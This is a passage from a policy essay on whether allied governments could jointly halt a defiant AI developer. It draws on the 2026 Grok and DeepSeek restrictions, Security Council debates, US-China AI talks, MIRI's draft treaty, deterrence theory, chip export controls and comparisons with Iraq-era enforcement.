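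In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. It also said it would stop users from creating such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok in late January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, about three weeks after its block began.

The blocks probably helped bring about these changes, but it is hard to say how much. X also faced a possible British fine, a European investigation and criticism in its home country. The companies could easily satisfy the regulators by switching off one feature. The three Southeast Asian governments had also said what would end the blocks, and they kept their word, whereas Iraq never had such a clear assurance.

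### The restrictions on DeepSeek, 2025

A year earlier, several American allies had restricted the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Within two weeks of the model's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

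Most of the other governments restricted only their own staff. Taiwan barred public agencies from using DeepSeek, and on 4 February Australia told federal departments to remove it from their devices and systems. Both cited security risks. South Korean ministries blocked it on work computers, and the Czech government banned it from public administration in July. In the United States, the Navy, NASA and states including Texas adopted similar bans, but the public could still use the app.

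South Korea's data protection commission also suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed in late April after the company changed how it handled personal data. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent German users' data to China.

The governments were mainly concerned that the Chinese state might obtain their citizens' data or official secrets. The measures were not meant to stop DeepSeek from building more powerful models, and could hardly have done so. A company loses few customers when its app is banned from official phones. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power could run a copy without using the company's app or servers.

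These measures were similar because the governments had similar worries about China and, in some cases, had already dealt with a similar product. Australia had banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices in 2023. But each government decided separately, under its own rules, and they made no joint demand of DeepSeek. The company could satisfy South Korea without settling its dispute with Italy.

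### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council has debated AI repeatedly but has no settled way of dealing with it. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report, found that divisions among Council members, particularly the permanent ones, had limited agreement on formal decisions and statements about new technology. It suggested an informal group of experts to keep members informed.

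The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* says the Council has hardly begun to work out when AI would count as a threat to the peace under Chapter VII. It also says a special Council body on AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists.

The center is writing mainly about AI in warfare, where it may be unclear who launched an attack. A company that openly refused to stop training a model would be easier to identify, so the lack of agreement among the permanent members would matter more than the difficulty of assigning blame.

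On 23 September 2026, at a meeting that France had convened, the Council heard from the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that Amodei asked governments to do three things:

- agree not to let AI build biological weapons;
- work out how to verify what models are capable of;
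- set common standards for testing models, and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and asked for international cooperation. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Both executives also wanted governments to prevent any single company or country from holding too much of the power AI would bring.

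Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who co-chairs a scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025, called the dangers "real and imminent". He told the Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone.

These were requests for rules and tests. As reported, they did not include a penalty for developers that broke the rules or specify who would enforce them, whereas Resolution 687 came with inspectors and an embargo.

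Britain and France supported international rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and said governments must now regulate it the same way.

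The United States, which holds a veto on the Security Council, publicly rejected the rules that two of its closest allies were asking for. President Trump said that the United States would reject efforts to control AI while it was competing with China. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead invited allies to share in the benefits of the technology.

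On 28 September, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for a fair system of global AI governance built around the UN and said that China would keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, 2026). The call fits China's insistence on the Security Council's authority during the Iraq crises. But China risks little by supporting global rules while the United States is certain to oppose them, so these statements are weak evidence of what limits China would accept on its own developers.

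### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after the Council meeting, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Chinese Commerce Ministry had already announced a first discussion of AI, held during trade talks earlier in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

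The U.S. and Chinese governments published almost the same text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. One difference was the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version still referred to AI.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would have to disclose. Some compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not oblige either government to restrain a company. At the time of the agreement, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because they might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to *US-China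 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The next session of the dialogue was due in November. On 8 October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, would not give a date and referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

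Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. But the Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

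The next day Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention a separate session of the officials' dialogue. The leaders had discussed AI within the deadline, but it is unclear whether the dialogue met as planned. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

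Trump also repeated the American position at the Shenzhen summit, telling Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that he opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. But he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. This position left room for agreements with China on particular dangers, but not for an international body with power over American companies.

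On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Developers need such chips to train large models, so these controls come closer to limiting training than the measures against Grok or DeepSeek. But the American government wants to stay ahead of China, and has not offered to lift the controls if a particular Chinese developer stops its work.

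As part of its wider policy on AI supplies, the United States has signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Zeng (2026) reports for China News Service that when a reporter in Beijing asked Mao about the agreement, Mao answered that governments should not draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive circles. Allied governments can evidently cooperate on who receives the materials and equipment for AI, but that is a different commitment from agreeing to stop a developer, especially one in an allied country.

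### Companies that slowed down by themselves

The clearest restraint on AI development in 2026 came from developers. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development. Amodei warned that the slowdown might eventually let Chinese companies pull ahead. When asked about AI in September, Trump said, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need to slow it.

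Neither company was defying a government, so their decisions do not show what would happen if a company did. Governments acted within days or weeks when a product broke familiar rules on pornography, privacy or official security. No governments have yet jointly ordered a developer to stop training a model.

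## Whether allied governments would act together against a defiant AI developer

There is no record yet of governments jointly ordering a halt to AI training, so the best guides to how they would enforce one are detailed proposals and the measures they already use against China's chip industry. The proposals differ mainly over how much force enforcement would need. Most of the existing measures don't need a Security Council vote.

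### A draft agreement with inspections and force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the full text of a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

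The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs above 10²² need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models no larger than some already released.

An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. Three articles deal with suspected violations:

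- **Article X** provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another government's request. The Executive Council must approve each one, and the host country then has 24 hours to open the site. No country has to accept more than 20 a year.
- **Article XI** gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require the country to give up AI chips, call for sanctions or recommend action under Article XII.
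- **Article XII** lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the limits. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first.

Article XII resolves the question of automaticity by letting a state act without a prior vote. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. In 2003 the American government similarly held that any state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach.

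The draft bases this right to strike on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members could agree to tolerate such strikes, but a country outside the agreement would have good reason to call them aggression.

The draft improves on the terms imposed on Iraq in one respect, because it offers a much clearer assurance than Iraq ever had from Washington. A state that uses force must publish what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seek regime change. But relaxing the ban on training would take the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in place by refusing, a power known as a reverse veto.

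### Desert Fox as a precedent

Scher and colleagues cite UNSCOM and Operation Desert Fox as a precedent for Protective Actions, describing the episode as a response to Iraq's "nuclear noncompliance". But the IAEA had no complaint about Iraq's cooperation at the time, the Security Council had not expressly authorized the attack, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. The episode is a precedent for two governments using force on their own judgement, which Article XII would permit, but not for collective enforcement.

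A four-year gap in inspections would do more harm with AI than it did in Iraq, where the old weapons were already gone. A developer that survived an attack could rebuild in secret while its methods improved. The bombing of Iran in June 2025 also left other governments unsure where the country kept its enriched uranium.

The air strikes of January 1993 would support the draft better, because the whole Council had warned Iraq first and the demand was narrow. Even then, the Council did not vote on using force.

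### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. They argue that rival powers can already restrain each other without a treaty, through what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would dominate them or lose control of the system.

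The sabotage would escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attacks. Developers could not easily protect themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

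This kind of deterrence needs no Council vote and no allies, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that it is stable only while states can see and sabotage each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that all the important governments must already believe in the threat, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. In Debs and Monteiro's model of the Iraq war, a stronger state that cannot see what its rival is doing may attack even if the rival is building nothing.

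Deterrence is also of little use to a government that wants to stop a developer in an allied country, because it is hard to imagine Britain or Germany, for example, threatening a data centre in Texas.

### Whether enforcement would be needed at all

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments would hardly need to enforce an agreement. It assumes that states are rational, understand superintelligence and care above all about survival. On those assumptions, each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, because a race would risk war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks at home. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whatever its rival does.

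In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table contradicts their text and appears to swap these last two numbers.) Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q*, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). A state should therefore hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine, so even fairly poor verification would be enough.

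This result depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. The last two rows of the table use invented values.

| Value of racing alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival does too is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 12 | Never |

President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins with AI wins" suggests a value near the bottom of the table. Katzke and Futerman would say this underestimates the danger, and they may be right, but a government will act on its own estimate. Their model also treats each country as a single player. Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted to hold back, each would have to make its own companies obey.

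### Inspections that nobody requests

At a workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026, arms control specialists searched a treaty database for lessons about AI. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examine 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and report that formal challenge inspections "historically go uninvoked when a violator has a great-power patron". They give no figures for this, so it is better treated as expert judgement than as a measured result.

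The head of UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, chose which sites to inspect, so inspections could continue even after Russia and France began to defend Iraq in the Security Council.

Under the draft agreement, the United States or China could refuse an inspection on its own territory or a friendly country's. Having inspectors already at declared data centres would reduce the problem, but challenge inspections matter most for undeclared ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest making these inspections automatic, so that unusual computing use would trigger a visit without any government having to accuse another.

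*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a broader study by Wan, Tefera and colleagues from the same workshop, reports that nearly 40 per cent of 128 arms control agreements since 1817 had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Wan and colleagues see the treaty banning cluster munitions as an example of how states can bypass the great powers. In 2007 a group of states left a forum that required consensus, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote. The treaty gained 111 signatories, but China, Russia and the United States did not sign. Allied governments could use this method to agree on rules for AI, but the rules would not bind the countries where the leading developers work.

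### Measures that need no Council vote

Governments can restrict chip sales, close their markets to a product and freeze a company's assets under their own laws. Chip controls come closest to limiting what a developer can build, and allies have already imposed some together. In January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join American controls on chip-making equipment for China. Some officials called the result an "understanding" rather than a formal deal, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

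These controls have kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. But Chinese chipmakers have been buying older machines and adapting them, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes a bill in the US Congress that would press allied suppliers to close such gaps. The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, while trying to protect its equipment maker ASML from foreign interference, according to ioplus' *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*.

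Allies also impose export controls at different speeds. According to CEPA, an American research group, some American controls take effect as soon as they are published, whereas the European Union needs about a year to update its control list. A developer could finish a large training run in that time.

### Three hypothetical developers

Suppose a company keeps training a model after several allied governments have told it to stop, and its own government supports it. The example assumes this support because a government that opposed the training could close the data centre itself. The table compares a company in the United States, one in China, and one in a state that has neither a Security Council veto nor a powerful patron.

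| | United States | China | No veto or patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent matters most | Washington's | Beijing's for inspections; Washington's and its allies' for chip controls | The chip suppliers' and the Council's, including all five permanent members |
| Chip supply | Allies could slow future supply | Already restricted, with gaps | Suppliers could cut off nearly all of it |
| Market access | Allies could block products but might face American retaliation | Allies could block products, but the home market would remain | A broad ban would leave few customers |
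| Asset freezes | Possible only outside the United States | Possible only outside China | Effective if the main financial centres took part |
| Closest Iraq decision | March 2003 | December 1998 | November 2002 |

If the developer were American, Washington could veto any Council resolution against it. Its allies have some control over the supply of chips, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But the developer would keep the chips it already had, which last for several years, and the allies would be pressuring the country that protects them.

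Forethought, a research organization, argues that allies have influence because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. That influence may give them a say in how American companies use AI, but it is less useful for stopping a leading American company, because stopping one would weaken the side the allies are helping.

In March 2003 several allies withheld their support from Washington, but the war went ahead. Similarly, allied governments could probably keep an American developer's products out of their markets, as some governments did with Grok, but the training could continue.

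China could also veto Security Council action against a Chinese developer, but the United States and its allies would be more willing to act without the Council. Washington already requires licences for sales of advanced chips to companies in China, and its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres extended the requirement to exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response.

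These controls may slow a defiant company, but they give it no reason to obey, because it would still be unable to buy the chips if it complied. Iraq's leaders similarly concluded that complying would not end the oil embargo. To use the controls as leverage, the United States would have to offer to relax them, which would mean giving up part of its advantage over China.

The Council would probably divide as it did in December 1998. But a strike on a nuclear-armed country would be far more dangerous than bombing Iraq, so the allies would probably use only economic measures.

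If the developer has no protector on the Security Council, the Council could require every state to cut off its chips, money and cloud computing, much as it cut off Iraq's trade in 1990. Even without the Council, the developer's country would struggle to replace the missing chips. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies worked together, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

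MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as models for dealing with such a state. They are discouraging examples because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and years of sabotage and bombing did not settle the dispute with Iran.

The closest Iraqi parallel is November 2002, when all fifteen members of the Security Council demanded inspections but did not agree on when to use force. The Council would probably authorize force as it did in 1990 only in response to something as clear as the invasion of Kuwait.

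Joint action is easiest in this third case, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. A small state that took the lead might also find a patron quickly, because either power might prefer sharing the technology to destroying it.

### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

In enforcement against an AI developer, the host government's attitude matters much more than the company's. Iraq's government owned the weapons, controlled access to the sites and would itself suffer if the Council used force. A company has no army and cannot expel foreign inspectors, but its host government can refuse them entry. The host can also cut off the company's electricity or arrest its managers. No outside government could have done that to Saddam Hussein without an invasion.

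**Software can be copied.** UNSCOM could check Iraq's missiles against the number Iraq had bought, but a trained model is a file, and destroying one copy doesn't show whether others exist. The draft agreement is therefore meant to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Once such a model exists, governments would have to watch the chips that could run it as well as those that could train its successor.

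Better algorithms make this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. Their draft lets anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, without monitoring. At half of full speed, these would take about four years to complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations. After a little more than four years of such progress, an equally capable model could be trained with 10²² operations, which the same chips could finish in about two weeks. For this reason, the draft also bans research into more efficient training, but a few people with ordinary computers can do some of that research, so it would be much harder to police than a data centre.

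A chip embargo would be harder to evade than the embargo on Iraq. Iraq could trade through its neighbours, whereas advanced chips pass through a handful of companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries. But each supplier country would also have great power over the outcome. If the Netherlands or Taiwan refused to take part, the others could not easily make up for its absence.

**There is no agreed test for a violation.** Experts could work out whether an Iraqi missile exceeded the Council's range limit, but nobody could safely test whether an AI meets the draft's definition of superintelligence, which is AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft therefore limits computation and treats any unauthorized work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. These limits are clear and measurable, but a company could exceed them with a harmless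 model or stay below them with a dangerous one.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do instead of looking for a banned substance. Such inspectors would also be hard to recruit, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

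### The case for and against joint action

The best reason to expect joint action is that it would be easier than the war of 1991. A few governments control the supply of chips, and some of them have already agreed to withhold equipment from China at a cost to their own companies. They would not need the Council's permission or a large army. A company also has more to lose from a ban on its products than Saddam Hussein did, and it could comply simply by pausing a training run.

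Governments would also have a stronger common interest than they did in Iraq. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a system built anywhere would threaten every country, including the developer's own. Iraq's weapons never threatened France or China in that way, yet both voted to demand disarmament in 1991 and again in 2002. Governments would not have to agree completely about the danger, just as the Council sent inspectors back without settling whether to go to war.

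However, the governments whose consent matters most also have the most to gain from AI. The United States has rejected global controls on AI, and its chip policy is meant to keep it ahead of China. Other governments may therefore suspect that a demand to stop a Chinese developer is really an attempt to hold back a competitor. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, warns that targeting particular states with export controls for strategic advantage can undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general.

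Governments could also dispute the evidence. The Security Council split in 1998 and 2003 over what incomplete inspection findings meant, and predictions about a model that does not yet exist would be harder to judge. Governments would have to accept a definite loss of trade, and perhaps American retaliation, to prevent a harm that many of their advisers might doubt.

These objections are decisive for an American developer backed by Washington and nearly decisive for a Chinese one backed by Beijing. Allied governments would be more likely to restrict products or chips there than to stop the work. They could do much more if the host government wanted the developer stopped, because they could keep it from moving abroad and deny it chips elsewhere.

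A serious accident could change a host government's mind, much as the invasion of Kuwait led the Soviet Union to vote against Iraq, its old ally, within a day. But by then the developer would already have trained the model, and others might have copied it.
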